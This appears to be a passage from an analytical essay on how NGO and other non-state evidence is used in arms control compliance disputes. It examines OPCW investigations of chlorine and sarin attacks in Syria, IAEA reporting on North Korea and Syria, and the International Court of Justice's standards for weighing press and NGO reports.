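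The International Peace Institute (2017) lists a third possibility, an investigation that the Director-General opens after other serious allegations of use. This route matters most for non-state information because the Director-General can act on press or NGO reports without waiting for a government to adopt them.

The UN Secretary-General has a separate mechanism, which the General Assembly set up in 1987 and the Security Council endorsed the following year. Any UN member state can report a possible chemical or biological attack, and the Secretary-General can send experts to investigate. The accused state need not belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which mattered in 2013 because Syria had not yet joined. In March of that year, Syria itself asked for an investigation of an attack at Khan al-Assal, and Britain and France reported other incidents. The UN team was in Damascus in August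 when rockets carrying sarin, a nerve agent, struck the suburb of Ghouta. The team took its own samples there and confirmed the use of sarin, but its mandate did not include naming the attacker.

Part XI links the two systems by requiring the OPCW to cooperate closely with the Secretary-General, and to lend its resources if asked, in cases that involve a state outside the Convention or territory that no state party controls. Much of Syria fell outside government control during the war, so this rule arguably covered many attacks there even after Syria joined the Convention. The OPCW nevertheless created its own mission for those attacks.

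### The two missions in Syria

The Fact-Finding Mission is based on letters that the OPCW and the Syrian government exchanged in May 2014. According to the OPCW (2022), the Executive Council later endorsed the mission's terms. The OPCW also cites the Director-General's authority to uphold the Convention's object and purpose. The Executive Council and the UN Security Council both called on the mission to study all available information, from Syria or from others. An NGO could therefore approach the mission without a government sponsor.

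The mission could determine whether an attack had taken place, but not who was responsible. In 2015 the Security Council gave the second task to the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism. According to its *Fourth report* (2016), the Mechanism was to identify the people, groups or governments involved "to the greatest extent feasible". It closed in late 2017 after Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate. In June 2018 the Conference of the States Parties asked the OPCW's Secretariat to identify the perpetrators in the remaining cases. The Secretariat set up the Investigation and Identification Team, which began work in June 2019.

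Both missions often had to investigate from a distance. After the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, the Fact-Finding Mission sent an advance team within 24 hours but could not enter the town for security reasons. It worked from a neighbouring country instead, according to SCM's *OPCW Fact-Finding Mission Confirms Use of Chemical Weapons in Khan Shaykhun* (2017), a Syrian NGO's repost of the OPCW's announcement. Other people therefore had to find witnesses and bring objects out of the war zone.

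Syrian organisations did much of this work. The mission sought information from the Chemical Violations Documentation Center of Syria and from Syria Civil Defence, the volunteer rescue service better known as the White Helmets. The rescuers were also witnesses, since they had often been among the first at the scene and some had inhaled the gas.

The identification team later published conditions for this kind of help. It would not pay organisations for putting it in touch with witnesses. They had to ensure that nobody had pressured the witnesses, and to protect the witnesses' identities. The team did not approach anyone whom contact might endanger. It normally classified outside material at the OPCW's highest level of confidentiality, so the public cannot tell exactly what each NGO supplied.

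The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR 2026) says that it signed "Principles of Cooperation" with the team and has been a primary source for all its reports. In its own account of its Kafr Zeita investigation, the team confirms that it approached NGOs but does not rank them. There is no particular reason to doubt the cooperation. But the same SNHR statement contains careless errors, so investigators have to check even a well-informed NGO's figures. SNHR dates the fall of the Assad government to 2014 instead of 2024, and attributes 90% of documented chemical attacks to that government when its own count, 217 out of 222, comes to nearly 98%.

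### Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016

One evening in October 2016, a gas cylinder landed in a valley near Kafr Zeita, an opposition-held town in Hama province. People nearby noticed a smell like strong bleach and began to cough and struggle for breath, but no one died. News outlets and websites reported a gas attack, and the OPCW's staff used open sources to judge whether the reports were credible. The Director-General then gave the case to the Fact-Finding Mission, which conducted its first interview, by video link, on 3 October.

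The mission took until January 2022 to report reasonable grounds to believe that a chlorine cylinder had been used as a weapon. The identification team took up the case in March 2024. In its final report, the OPCW (2026) attributed the attack to a Syrian air force helicopter under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite army unit.

| Source | What it supplied | How investigators tested it |
|---|---|---|
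| Victims, medics, rescuers and other witnesses | 53 statements across the two investigations | Comparison of accounts; two toxicologists reviewed anonymised versions |
| Al Maghara Hospital | A list of 23 admitted casualties | Comparison with what staff and rescuers remembered |
| People at the scene | Photographs and videos | Metadata, location of the landscape, interviews |
| People who recovered the cylinder | The object itself | Matching with photographs, then laboratory and ballistic work |
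| Satellite imagery providers | Images of airbases and terrain | Analysis by specialists |
| Syria under Assad | Names of witnesses, documents, questions about the cylinder | Interviews in Syria and exchanges of diplomatic notes |
| Syria's new government | Flight records for Hama airbase | Review by experts |

The Fact-Finding Mission used open-source reports to plan its work and to compare with other evidence, but kept them out of its final analysis. It gave weight to original files obtained from witnesses. Of the 122 photographs it collected with metadata (the time, place and other details stored in a file), 65 had a date and location that fitted the accounts. The other 57 were repeats or had inaccurate times, and the investigators checked their content against the better-documented pictures. NGOs therefore have good reason to keep original files, because copies on social media may have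 lost their metadata.

#### The cylinder's missing months

Local people recovered the cylinder on 2 October 2016, but the OPCW did not receive it until 12 April 2017, so it was outside the organisation's control for six months. The mission asked for more documents before treating it as evidence, and in February 2018 it obtained information that let it link the cylinder to the attack. Photographs of the recovery had metadata dated 2 October, the landscape in them matched the valley, and the mission interviewed people who appeared in them.

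These checks make it very likely that the cylinder in the OPCW's store was the one in the photographs, and a munitions specialist later reached the same conclusion independently. The checks cannot show everything that happened to the cylinder before April 2017. It remained possible that somebody had staged the scene with an empty commercial cylinder or one left over from an earlier attack.

The identification team tested both ideas in the laboratory. In October 2024 it took 12 samples from the cylinder: six of rust, four of paint and two from the broken brass valve. OPCW-approved laboratories found about seven times as much chloride in the rust on the neck as in the rust on the body. They also found a chlorinated fatty acid in the paint, at 21 times the level near the neck as further down. Both results were consistent with a release of chlorine from the top. But bleach can also leave this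 acid in paint, so the paint result alone was not conclusive.

The colour of the brass valve helped rule out bleach. Brass is an alloy of copper and zinc, and chlorine gas strips zinc from its surface, leaving reddish copper. In experiments, brass exposed to chlorine gas turned red-brown within 30 minutes, while a bleach solution turned it black-green and hydrochloric acid browned it only slightly within a day. A photograph that first responders took on 2 October 2016 shows the broken valve with a red-brown surface.

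The colour also helped to date the exposure. Photographs taken after another chlorine attack, at Saraqib in 2018, showed a similar valve changing colour within two weeks as corrosion covered the copper. The Kafr Zeita valve had therefore been exposed to chlorine only recently, and the team knew of no other attack nearby at the time that could explain the exposure. The picture is stronger evidence against staging because local rescuers could not have known that the valve's colour would matter eight years later.

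#### From the cylinder to the airbase

A ballistics expert calculated that the damage required an impact at about 120 metres per second, with the cylinder's nose striking the ground almost squarely. A second expert ran more than 40,000 simulations to see how it could have reached that speed. A helicopter could have dropped it from above roughly 550 to 800 metres, depending on the helicopter's speed. A plane would have had to fly unusually slowly below 150 metres, in a direction that no witness described. The team also ruled out a hand drop, because nothing nearby was high enough, and a home-made cannon, because the cylinder was too big.

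To find the helicopter's base, the team looked at 13 airfields within range. Opposition groups with no aircraft held six of them, and another was an unlikely starting point because it was close to the front. Satellite images showed suitable helicopters at four of the remaining six. At least five spotters, people who watched for aircraft and warned others by radio, pointed to Hama. Based on this evidence and advice from former pilots and military experts, the team settled on Hama.

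This inference is less secure than the one about chlorine. In September 2025 Syria's new government gave the team flight records for Hama, and they show no suitable helicopter taking off at the right time. Experts told the team that leaving a chemical mission out of the records would fit Syria's secrecy practices. That is plausible, but it means that no flight records could have cleared the previous government. The attribution to Hama therefore depends on the spotters, the satellite images and the elimination of other bases.

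Some witness accounts also conflict with the team's timeline. At least 14 people described a yellow cloud lit by the setting sun, but by the team's figures the sun set at 18:16, at least 44 minutes before the attack. Some witnesses, interviewed years later, may have merged memories of different moments. The discrepancy barely weakens the finding on chlorine, which also rests on physical evidence, but it shows why the investigators were wise not to rely on memory alone.

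### What "reasonable grounds to believe" required

The identification team's standard of proof is a "sufficient and reliable body of information", which is common among international fact-finding bodies and lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that many criminal courts require. In practice, the team looked for agreement between independent kinds of evidence and asked whether any other explanation fitted them all, so no single photograph or statement had to prove the case.

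This allowed the team to use material with an imperfect history, but not everything it received. It had audio recordings said to capture the pilot talking to flight control at Hama. These would have been powerful evidence, but the team could not authenticate them, so it did not count them as proof. It also declined to say who had ordered this particular attack, because it could not establish the chain of command with enough certainty.

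The missions have not always found against the Assad government. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* reports the finding that a government helicopter killed 43 people with chlorine in 2018. But the team's fourth report, in 2024, blamed the Islamic State group (ISIS) for an attack at Marea. A state's allegation could also fail the "reasonable grounds" test, as an NGO's could. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Damascus had accused ISIS of using toxic chemicals against a rival group in 2017, but the OPCW found "no reasonable grounds" to conclude that it had.

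Even when the evidence meets the standard, the team cannot assign criminal guilt or make a final finding that a country has broken the Convention. It reports to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, and passes its evidence to a UN body that prepares files for prosecutors. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, said after the Douma report that it was "up to the international community to take action".

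### Russia's and Syria's objections

Russia argued that the 2018 decision gave the Secretariat a power that the Convention does not provide. In Russia's view, the Conference had in effect amended the treaty by an ordinary vote, and only the Security Council could decide who was to blame. The OPCW relies on Article VIII, under which the Conference oversees the Convention's implementation and reviews compliance with it.

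The OPCW has the better argument, provided the team sticks to facts. The Conference can hardly review compliance with a ban on chemical weapons if nobody may tell it who used them. Part XI also requires investigators to report any information from their work that might help identify the weapons' origin. Russia can fairly reply that naming a military unit goes much further than recording impurities in a sample. But its appeal to the Security Council was hard to accept as sincere, because its veto had ended the Council's investigation a few months earlier.

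The vote in June 2018 was 82 to 24. That November, Russia and China proposed a group of experts to review the new arrangement, and the Conference rejected the proposal by 82 votes to 30. The losing states did not accept that a majority could settle the legal question. Syria refused to deal with the team, and the Conference could not get the investigators into the country, although it had authorised the investigation without Syria's consent.

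The objections about custody are harder to dismiss, because an unbroken record from the moment of collection is better than one that starts when a third party hands over a sample. Russia complained that the missions used samples their own inspectors had not collected, and that the White Helmets, who receive money from Western governments, had staged attacks. Syria called the report on Saraqib "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*.

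The OPCW documents custody "from the moment of collection or receipt". The words "or receipt" cover material from NGOs, so the OPCW does not claim to have a record going back to collection in every case. For the period before receipt, it requires support from photographs, video, forensic work or witnesses. This is a reasonable substitute where a government keeps inspectors out. Without it, a government could block an investigation by closing the site and then objecting that the inspectors had not collected the samples themselves.

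Syria's request to have its own experts examine the Kafr Zeita cylinder deserved a serious hearing. In July 2021 the Secretariat asked Syria for any information about the cylinder, and Syria answered with a request for clearer images and a list of questions. It asked for the examination in August. The Secretariat supplied the images and repeated its request for information, and the two sides exchanged notes until December without producing anything new. A supervised examination would have been a fair way to test a disputed object, as long as it left the surfaces intact for later sampling.

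The OPCW also decided not to visit the site in 2021, although Syria had said it could support a visit. The mission reasoned that traces of chlorine would no longer be reliable after more than four years. In March of that year, Russian forces had also announced that they had destroyed the tunnels there, including the hospital. Those are good scientific reasons, but the decision made it easier for critics to say that the investigators preferred to work at a distance.

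Syria also argued that using gas in an open valley would have served no military purpose. That argument is weak because the cylinder landed beside ventilation openings above a cave that an armed group used as a command post, and chlorine is heavier than air, so it could sink into the cave.

The team's first report, in April 2020, concerned three attacks at Ltamenah in March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this was the first time the Secretariat had formally accused a party of using chemical weapons. In July the Executive Council voted 29 to 3, with nine abstentions and Russia, China and Iran against, to give Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and to hold office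 in the organisation.

The states that voted for the suspension considered the Secretariat's finding and Syria's failure to do what the Council had asked. They did not rule on each photograph or sample.

### Syria since Assad, and Ukraine

Bashar al-Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024. The new government promised the OPCW full access, and a member of the identification team entered the country for the first time in February 2025. Security and logistical problems still kept the team from reaching Kafr Zeita before it finished its work. The Conference has since asked the Executive Council to consider restoring Syria's rights.

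Access to Syria soon led to discoveries that years of investigation from outside had not. In May 2026 the OPCW reported that dozens of undeclared chemical weapons had been found there, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* quotes Syria's ambassador, Mohamad Katoub, who doubts that his country will ever be able to make a completely accurate declaration. It also reports that the OPCW had to evacuate its team on 17 March over security concerns.

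NGOs and rescuers could document attacks because they witnessed them, but hidden stockpiles in government territory were much harder for them to find. SNHR nevertheless argues that a discovery of hexamine, a chemical that earlier investigators had linked to the Assad government's sarin, shows systematic concealment that meets the threshold for referring Syria to the General Assembly or the Security Council. The find may well strengthen the earlier conclusions about sarin. A referral would still need a decision by the OPCW's member states, who may see little purpose in one while the new government is cooperating.

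In the war in Ukraine, the main accuser is the Ukrainian government, which controls many of the places where the alleged attacks happened. It accuses Russia of using toxic chemicals at the front, including riot-control agents, which the Convention forbids as a method of warfare. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent. Russia denies the accusations and has made similar ones against Ukraine.

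Ukraine asked the OPCW for technical assistance visits, a cooperative procedure that involves no formal accusation against another state. After the first, in November 2024, the OPCW reported that laboratories had found CS, a type of tear gas, in a grenade and in soil from a trench near the village of Illinka. Ukraine had supplied the samples, and the OPCW's team checked the record of their custody and interviewed witnesses. In 2025, the OPCW reported CS again after each of two more visits. Identifying who had used it was not a purpose of any of the three visits.

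The identification team cannot take over these cases, because its mandate covers only Syria. But the 2018 decision lets the Secretariat help any party investigating an attack on its own territory to identify the perpetrators, if that party asks. Ukraine could therefore request this help without a new vote in the Conference. It also needs NGOs less than the investigators in Syria did, because its own soldiers and officials can collect the samples. Russia could then object that the evidence comes from the army it is fighting, and the OPCW would again have to show that the samples were reliable even though its inspectors had not collected them.

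## Who may cite a non-state finding, and what it can prove

A non-state finding enters a formal debate about compliance only when somebody with the right to speak raises it. A government can present it as part of its own case, and a secretariat can put it in a report. An NGO can at most attend some of the larger conferences as an observer. How much the finding proves depends on who is judging. The IAEA Board and the OPCW's member states decide by voting. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, has developed tests for weighing press and NGO reports, mostly in cases about wars and atrocities.

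### How a government raises a finding

A government that wants the IAEA Board to discuss the undeclared hall can ask for an item on the agenda. The Director General drafts the agenda in consultation with the Board's chairman, but must include every item that any member of the Agency requests, according to the rules of procedure quoted in *Reporting to the Board of Governors* (Hibbs, 2011). Members without a seat on the Board therefore have this right too. In theory, a government could paralyse the Board with requests. Hibbs writes that a practice of consensus had prevented this, although by 2011 the Board had given up consensus on many important issues.

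Under paragraph 21 of INFCIRC/153, the inspected country can also ask the Board to consider any question about how to interpret or apply its safeguards agreement, and the Board must invite it to the discussion. A country that thought the secretariat was giving an NGO's report too much weight could object this way.

Governments adopt non-state findings to different degrees. A delegate who mentions worrying press reports and asks the country concerned to comment vouches only that the reports exist. If she says her government has concluded that a hall there is an enrichment plant, she has adopted the finding and must expect questions about how her government knows. Diplomats often prefer just to cite press reports because this raises the subject at little risk.

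That caution can hurt a government that later wants to go to court. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued Britain, India and Pakistan over nuclear disarmament. The International Court of Justice dismissed all three cases in 2016 without considering their substance. It held that no legal dispute had existed, because the Marshall Islands had not made clear enough beforehand that it was accusing them of a breach.

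The Gambia avoided this mistake when it accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. In October 2019, a month before filing its case, it sent Myanmar a diplomatic note that relied on the reports of a UN fact-finding mission and rejected Myanmar's denials. In 2022 the Court cited that note as one reason for finding that a dispute existed.

The Gambia had no investigators of its own in Myanmar. Its justice minister, Dawda Jallow, told the judges that it had sued "after reviewing credible reports" of the violence, according to UN News (2026). NGOs wrote some of those reports but could not have sued, because only states can bring a case to the International Court of Justice. A state can, however, choose who represents it. The Gambia's delegation included Matthew Smith of Fortify Rights, a human rights group that had investigated the killings, and Maung Tun Khin of the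 Burmese Rohingya Organisation UK, according to the court's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026).

### What a secretariat may pass on

The IAEA's Director General has wide discretion over what to report to the Board. Rule 8(a) of the Board's procedure requires him to notify the Board urgently of "any fact which may require its intervention". The rule does not specify a source, so the fact could come from an NGO, although an unverified claim is arguably not yet a fact.

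Director General Yukiya Amano used this discretion in his report of 2 September 2011, which included two paragraphs on what North Korea had told and shown Siegfried Hecker. By then, IAEA inspectors had not worked in the country for more than two years. Hecker, a Stanford University scholar and former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, had visited North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear centre as a private citizen in November 2010. His hosts showed him a uranium enrichment plant, which he later described as a complete centrifuge plant that appeared to be running.

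Some people at the Agency's headquarters told Hibbs that this was unusual. Hecker's account was not official information from a member state, and the Agency had not verified it, so legally it might even be hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside a hearing and offered there as proof that its contents are true. Courts in some countries exclude much of it because nobody can question the person who made the statement.

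The objection has some force against what Hecker's hosts told him about the plant's capacity and purpose, which he had no instruments to check, but less against his description of the centrifuges, which he had seen himself. In any case, hearsay rules limit what a court may treat as proof, and Amano was informing governments of an account whose origin they knew. They could discount it as they saw fit, which would have been much harder if Amano had stated as fact that North Korea had a working enrichment plant.

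But Arab states had a fair complaint about consistency. They had asked Amano to report on Israel's nuclear capabilities to the 2010 General Conference, and his report contained very little. The secretariat explained that it had official information only on the few Israeli activities under safeguards, through an older and narrower type of agreement. According to Hibbs, it would not deal with unverified or unofficial claims about Israeli nuclear weapons.

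North Korea and Israel had different obligations. North Korea had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, and the Agency maintained that this agreement was still in force, so an enrichment plant at Yongbyon clearly fell within the Agency's remit. Israel had made no such promise about the sites that interested the Arab states. This difference explains why the Agency could demand more from North Korea, but it is a weaker reason for quoting a private visitor to North Korea and nobody on Israel. In 1986, the *Sunday Times* had published photographs and testimony from Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear centre. Amano could have summarised that account and labelled it unverified without claiming any right to inspect Dimona.

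A related worry is that a government could quietly persuade a secretariat to relay a private finding. The finding would then come through a body that looks neutral, and the government would never have to defend it. At a closed briefing on Amano's North Korea report, Iran's ambassador, Soltanieh, questioned the procedure by which Directors General report on individual countries, though he did not attack the use of Hecker's account. Hibbs had a hunch that Japan and South Korea might have encouraged Amano to write a long history of North Korea's programme.

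A secretariat can also state its own conclusion instead of only relaying information. Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute requires inspectors to report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. Director General Hans Blix declared North Korea in non-compliance in March 1993, shortly before the Board confirmed it. In the five later cases up to 2011, the Board made the declaration itself. Hibbs argued that a finding by the secretariat would look less political than a contested vote. That is probably true of a finding based on samples and measurements, but if the secretariat had relied mainly on a newspaper or an NGO, the accused state would challenge the secretariat's judgement.

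### NGOs in the room

The IAEA Board and the OPCW's Executive Council normally meet in private, without NGOs. NGOs can attend larger meetings, such as the IAEA's General Conference and the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, and conferences that review the Non-Proliferation Treaty usually set aside a session for NGO speeches. An NGO could use such a speech to describe its satellite images to almost every government. No delegation would have to reply, and the speech would not start any of the deadlines that a state's formal question does.

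In practice, NGOs achieve more by briefing delegates privately or at events around the conference. A small foreign ministry may have nobody who can interpret a satellite image, so a good briefing can determine whether the ministry speaks at all. This influence depends on the NGO's reputation and its contacts among diplomats, and treaty rules on observers do not cover it.

### Information that goes in but does not come out

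An NGO that sends its findings to the IAEA will seldom learn what happened to them, because of the confidentiality rule in paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153. The rule has two exceptions. The IAEA may give specific information to the Board and to staff who need it for their work. It may also publish summaries about safeguarded nuclear material, but only if the Board decides to and the countries directly concerned agree.

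The rule protects commercial secrets and plant designs, and states would probably tell the Agency less without it. It also prevents the Agency from correcting outsiders. Suppose the country convinces inspectors that the undeclared hall makes industrial pumps. The Agency closes the question, but the NGO is not told and keeps describing the hall as a suspected enrichment plant, and newspapers repeat the claim. The country can end the confusion by publishing its own explanation, as Iran has sometimes done with its letters to the Agency. A country with a military reason for secrecy may prefer to accept the suspicion.

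A government that passed on the same images would come under the same rule, since paragraph 5 also covers states. But a government on the Board receives the Director General's reports and can question him about them. These reports often leak, so an NGO may also find out eventually, though in less detail and without being able to ask questions. Until then, the NGO cannot treat the Agency's silence as confirmation, because the Agency would also stay silent if it had proved the NGO wrong.

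### Which disputes can reach a judge

Few accusations of cheating on an arms control treaty could ever come before a court, because most of the treaties let either side refuse.

| Treaty | Where a dispute may go | Whether one side can take it there alone |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | Three arbitrators | Yes, except over the Board's findings under paragraph 19 |
| IAEA Statute | International Court of Justice | Yes, on the Statute's meaning or application, if negotiation fails |
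| Non-Proliferation Treaty | No provision | No |
| Test-ban treaty, once in force | International Court of Justice | No, both sides must consent |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | International Court of Justice | No, both sides must consent |
| Genocide Convention | International Court of Justice | Yes, unless a state has opted out of the clause |

States can also accept the Court's jurisdiction in advance for disputes in general, which is how the Marshall Islands tried to bring its cases. Several of the countries most likely to be accused, including Russia and China, have not done so. The organs of the IAEA, the OPCW and the future test-ban organisation can ask the Court for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises it. An advisory opinion is not binding, but it could settle questions such as whether a secretariat may rely on press reports.

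The Court's rules give NGOs slightly more scope in advisory cases than in disputes between states. An international NGO may submit a statement on its own initiative, but the statement does not become part of the case file. The Court treats it like any other publication, which governments and intergovernmental organisations may cite in their own arguments. The NGO therefore still needs one of them to adopt its finding. The one exception is that the Court may appoint any individual or organisation to carry out an enquiry or give an expert opinion, so it could in principle appoint the NGO's image analyst.

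### The Court's early caution about the press

The Court's best-known statement on newspapers comes from *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). Nicaragua accused the United States of arming rebels and mining its harbours. The United States withdrew before the hearings on the merits, so the judges had to test Nicaragua's evidence themselves. They held that press articles and books, even those that seem objective, are not "evidence capable of proving facts" and can only help to corroborate a fact that other evidence supports.

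The judges also warned that many reports may go back to a single source, in which case they prove no more than that source does. This applies to the undeclared hall, because the several newspapers that carried the story all got it from the NGO. The Court gave more weight to official statements, particularly those in which officials acknowledged facts unfavourable to their own government, since people seldom invent such facts.

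North Korea's tour for Hecker comes close to an official statement of that kind. But the regime wanted the world to know about its centrifuges, so it may have exaggerated.

In *Armed Activities* (2005), the Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda over its military intervention. The judges preferred evidence from the time of the events, given by people with direct knowledge, and were wary of material prepared for the case. They gave special attention to a Ugandan judicial commission that had heard witnesses under cross-examination. When considering Uganda's relations with one rebel movement, they set aside reports by two NGOs, the International Crisis Group and Human Rights Watch, along with magazine articles and even parts of a report by the UN Secretary-General. They considered such items uncorroborated, second-hand or partisan, or found that the text did not support the Congo's claims.

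Press reports could still have helped. In 1980, in a case about American hostages in Tehran, the Court had accepted newspaper coverage that was "wholly consistent and concordant" on the main facts. In 2005, it found that the coverage of an airborne attack at Kitona was not consistent, and held that the Congo had not proved Uganda's part in it. But it found against Uganda on the killing and torture of civilians because credible sources, mostly from the UN, agreed with each other. On both claims, the Court based its decision on whether independent sources agreed.

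### Method in the genocide cases

In 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the Court examined reports more closely than before, considering where each one came from, how it was produced and what kind of information it contained. The judges contrasted an anonymous press report with the product of a careful, court-like process. They found that a UN report on the Srebrenica massacre had "considerable authority" because the people who prepared it were independent and had used comprehensive sources. They also relied heavily on the findings of the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which had already tried some of the people responsible.

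The Court required "fully conclusive" proof because genocide is such a grave charge. It applied the same standard in 2015, when it rejected genocide claims by Croatia and Serbia against each other. Croatia had submitted many witness statements, and the judges gave no weight to those that the witnesses had neither signed nor later confirmed. When an NGO interviews people inside a secret programme, a signature can endanger the witness, but an unsigned statement may be worthless in court. The NGO and the witness therefore have to decide at the time of the interview whether the witness will sign.

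### The Gambia v. Myanmar

The Gambia's case was harder than Bosnia's in one respect, because no criminal tribunal had first established the facts. Adnan's *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* (2026), written before the ruling, describes how the two sides argued over UN and NGO reports in January 2026. Myanmar's lawyers said that such reports have no inherent weight and deserve only as much as their sources, methods, quality and access to the events justify. This is a reasonable test, and close to the one the Court set in 2007. Their argument about access was weaker, since Myanmar itself had refused to cooperate with the investigators.

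Myanmar criticized NGO reports in particular, calling them hearsay that deserved little or no weight. According to Fortify Rights (2026), The Gambia asked the judges to give the group's work "substantial weight" because satellite images and survivors' testimony supported it. Myanmar's lead counsel, Christopher Staker, told the Court that nobody could assume a report cited for a fact "necessarily supports that fact, much less that it proves that fact", as Courthouse News reported. He was right that a cited report may not support the fact, which is often overlooked. Lawyers and governments sometimes cite reports for claims that do not appear in them, which is one of the faults the Court had found in 2005.

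One remedy for the hearsay objection was to bring witnesses to court. Legal Action Worldwide, an EU-funded NGO, helped victims travel to The Hague to testify, according to the European Commission (2026). Judges and opposing lawyers can question witnesses who appear in person, which largely removes the objection.

On 19 November 2026 the Court ruled, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide. It was the first time the Court had found a state responsible for committing genocide, as Justice in Conflict's *What the ICJ’s ruling means for our understanding of genocide* (2026) notes. The judgment's section on third-party fact-finding deals separately with two UN bodies, the fact-finding mission and the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM). It has no separate heading for NGO reports, but this does not mean the judges ignored them.

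The IIMM collects and preserves evidence of serious crimes in Myanmar. Its own account, *ICJ*, says the judges gave considerable weight to its witness statements and six of its analytical reports because its methods were demanding. The IIMM had given both parties selected material, including 40 detailed witness statements. It shared information only if the people who had provided it agreed, and it removed identifying details where necessary. An NGO could copy much of this, including giving the accused state the same material as the accuser.

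The Gambia also alleged that Myanmar had deliberately imposed living conditions meant to destroy the Rohingya. deHahn (2026) reports in *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* that the Court found too little evidence for this. The judges accepted the allegations of three other kinds of genocidal act: killings, serious bodily or mental harm, and measures to prevent births.

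Intent was the hardest point to prove, because no document or speech stated it outright. The majority inferred it from the pattern of the attacks, under a test that requires genocidal intent to be the only reasonable explanation. The six dissenting judges agreed that Myanmar's forces had committed serious violations. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, they thought that forced displacement or collective punishment could also reasonably explain the violations.

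An arms control dispute could easily take the same course. Both sides could accept that the NGO's satellite images are genuine and that eleven shipments of equipment arrived next door, and still disagree about whether the hall has an innocent industrial use. A court would probably require less certainty about an undeclared building than about genocide, but it would still need a reason to reject the country's explanation.

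Myanmar also argued that the Court could place "no reliance" on the UN mission's findings, because the mission had used a lower standard of proof. Adnan rightly calls this argument conceptually unstable. A court can apply its own standard to the mission's interviews and images, as long as it does not treat the mission's conclusion as a court's finding. By the same reasoning, a judge could use an NGO's report that calls something merely probable, provided the report sets out the underlying evidence.

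### The grade for Syria's reactor

The IAEA Board has no fixed standard of proof like the Court's, but in 2011 it acted on a finding for which the secretariat had stated its level of confidence. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Al-Kibar, near Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Neither Israel nor the United States explained the attack publicly at the time. That October the Institute for Science and International Security, the NGO that had earlier published images of Natanz, identified the probable site in commercial satellite images and suggested that the building might have been a reactor. The United States did not give the Agency its own information, which included photographs taken inside the building, until April 2008. By then Syria had cleared the ruins and built a new structure.

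Inspectors visited in June 2008 and found particles of processed uranium. Syria said the building had been a non-nuclear military site and the uranium came from Israeli missiles. It refused to discuss the matter in any detail for the next three years. This left the Agency with photographs from a government with an interest in the case, satellite images from before and after the attack, a few samples from a site that Syria had cleaned up, and no credible explanation from Syria.

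According to Hibbs, the secretariat expressed its confidence on a new scale, similar to one that analysts at American national laboratories use. In May 2011 Amano reported that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. This was the highest grade, above "likely", "less likely" and "unlikely", and meant that the safeguards department was highly confident. On 9 June the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in non-compliance for building the reactor without telling the Agency.

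The grade applied to the conclusion, not to any single source. This was sensible because each source had an obvious weakness. The American photographs might have been selective, the satellite images could not show what was under the roof, and the samples were small. Together they were much harder to dismiss, especially since the photographs came from a government and the Agency found the uranium through its own sampling. An NGO's finding can contribute to such a grade even if it would earn only "less likely" on its own.

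Hibbs thought that governors would be unwise to act on anything graded lower, because they might rely on bad or politically motivated information. His advice is good, but the safeguards agreement sets no minimum grade, and the Board can report a state under paragraph 19 without proof of a breach. "Very likely" leaves more room for doubt than the Court's "fully convinced". The Board could accept that doubt because it was asking Syria to fix the problem and reporting it to the Security Council, not ordering compensation or convicting anyone.

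Syria's silence contributed to the result, and a court might also have given it weight. In the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, about mines that damaged British warships off Albania, the International Court of Justice held that when the evidence lies entirely in the accused state's territory, the other side may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. Silence cannot replace evidence altogether, though, because a state may have legitimate military secrets at the site.

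Later discoveries have tended to support the assessment. In 2025 the Agency reported finding natural uranium particles at another Syrian site, one of three it suspected were connected to the reactor.

### Whether adoption makes a finding stronger

A government may have its own satellites and intelligence reports, and if it has used them to check an NGO's finding, its support is further evidence for that finding. Repeating the finding without such a check doesn't necessarily make it more reliable, although a government has more to lose than an NGO if the claim is false.

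A government's backing often does not make a non-state finding more reliable. In February 2003, as the United States and Britain made their case for war against Iraq, the British government published a dossier on how Iraq hid its weapons. Officials had copied long passages, without acknowledgement, from an article by Ibrahim al-Marashi, a postgraduate student, which drew on documents from around 1991. They had also changed some of the wording, so that Iraqi help for "opposition groups" abroad became support for "terrorist organisations". The US secretary of state, Colin Powell, then praised the dossier in a speech to the Security Council. Two governments had now vouched for al-Marashi's work without making it more reliable, and the changes had made it less so. Other delegations could not weigh it properly because they did not know where it came from.

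Adoption can also make a finding look weaker, even though the finding is no less accurate. Under the Court's tests, a report from a neutral source deserves more trust than one from an interested party. Once a rival government uses an NGO's images in its case, the accused country can portray the NGO as that government's instrument, particularly if the NGO's staff join the delegation. The NGO can protect its reputation by publishing the images first and giving the same files to anyone who asks.

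A government that adopts a non-state finding always becomes answerable for the claim. It can face questions in the Board and, under the test-ban treaty, a penalty for an abusive request. The accused country also gets an opponent with whom it can negotiate. These are substantial procedural benefits, but they don't help establish whether the claim is true, such as whether a hall contains centrifuges.

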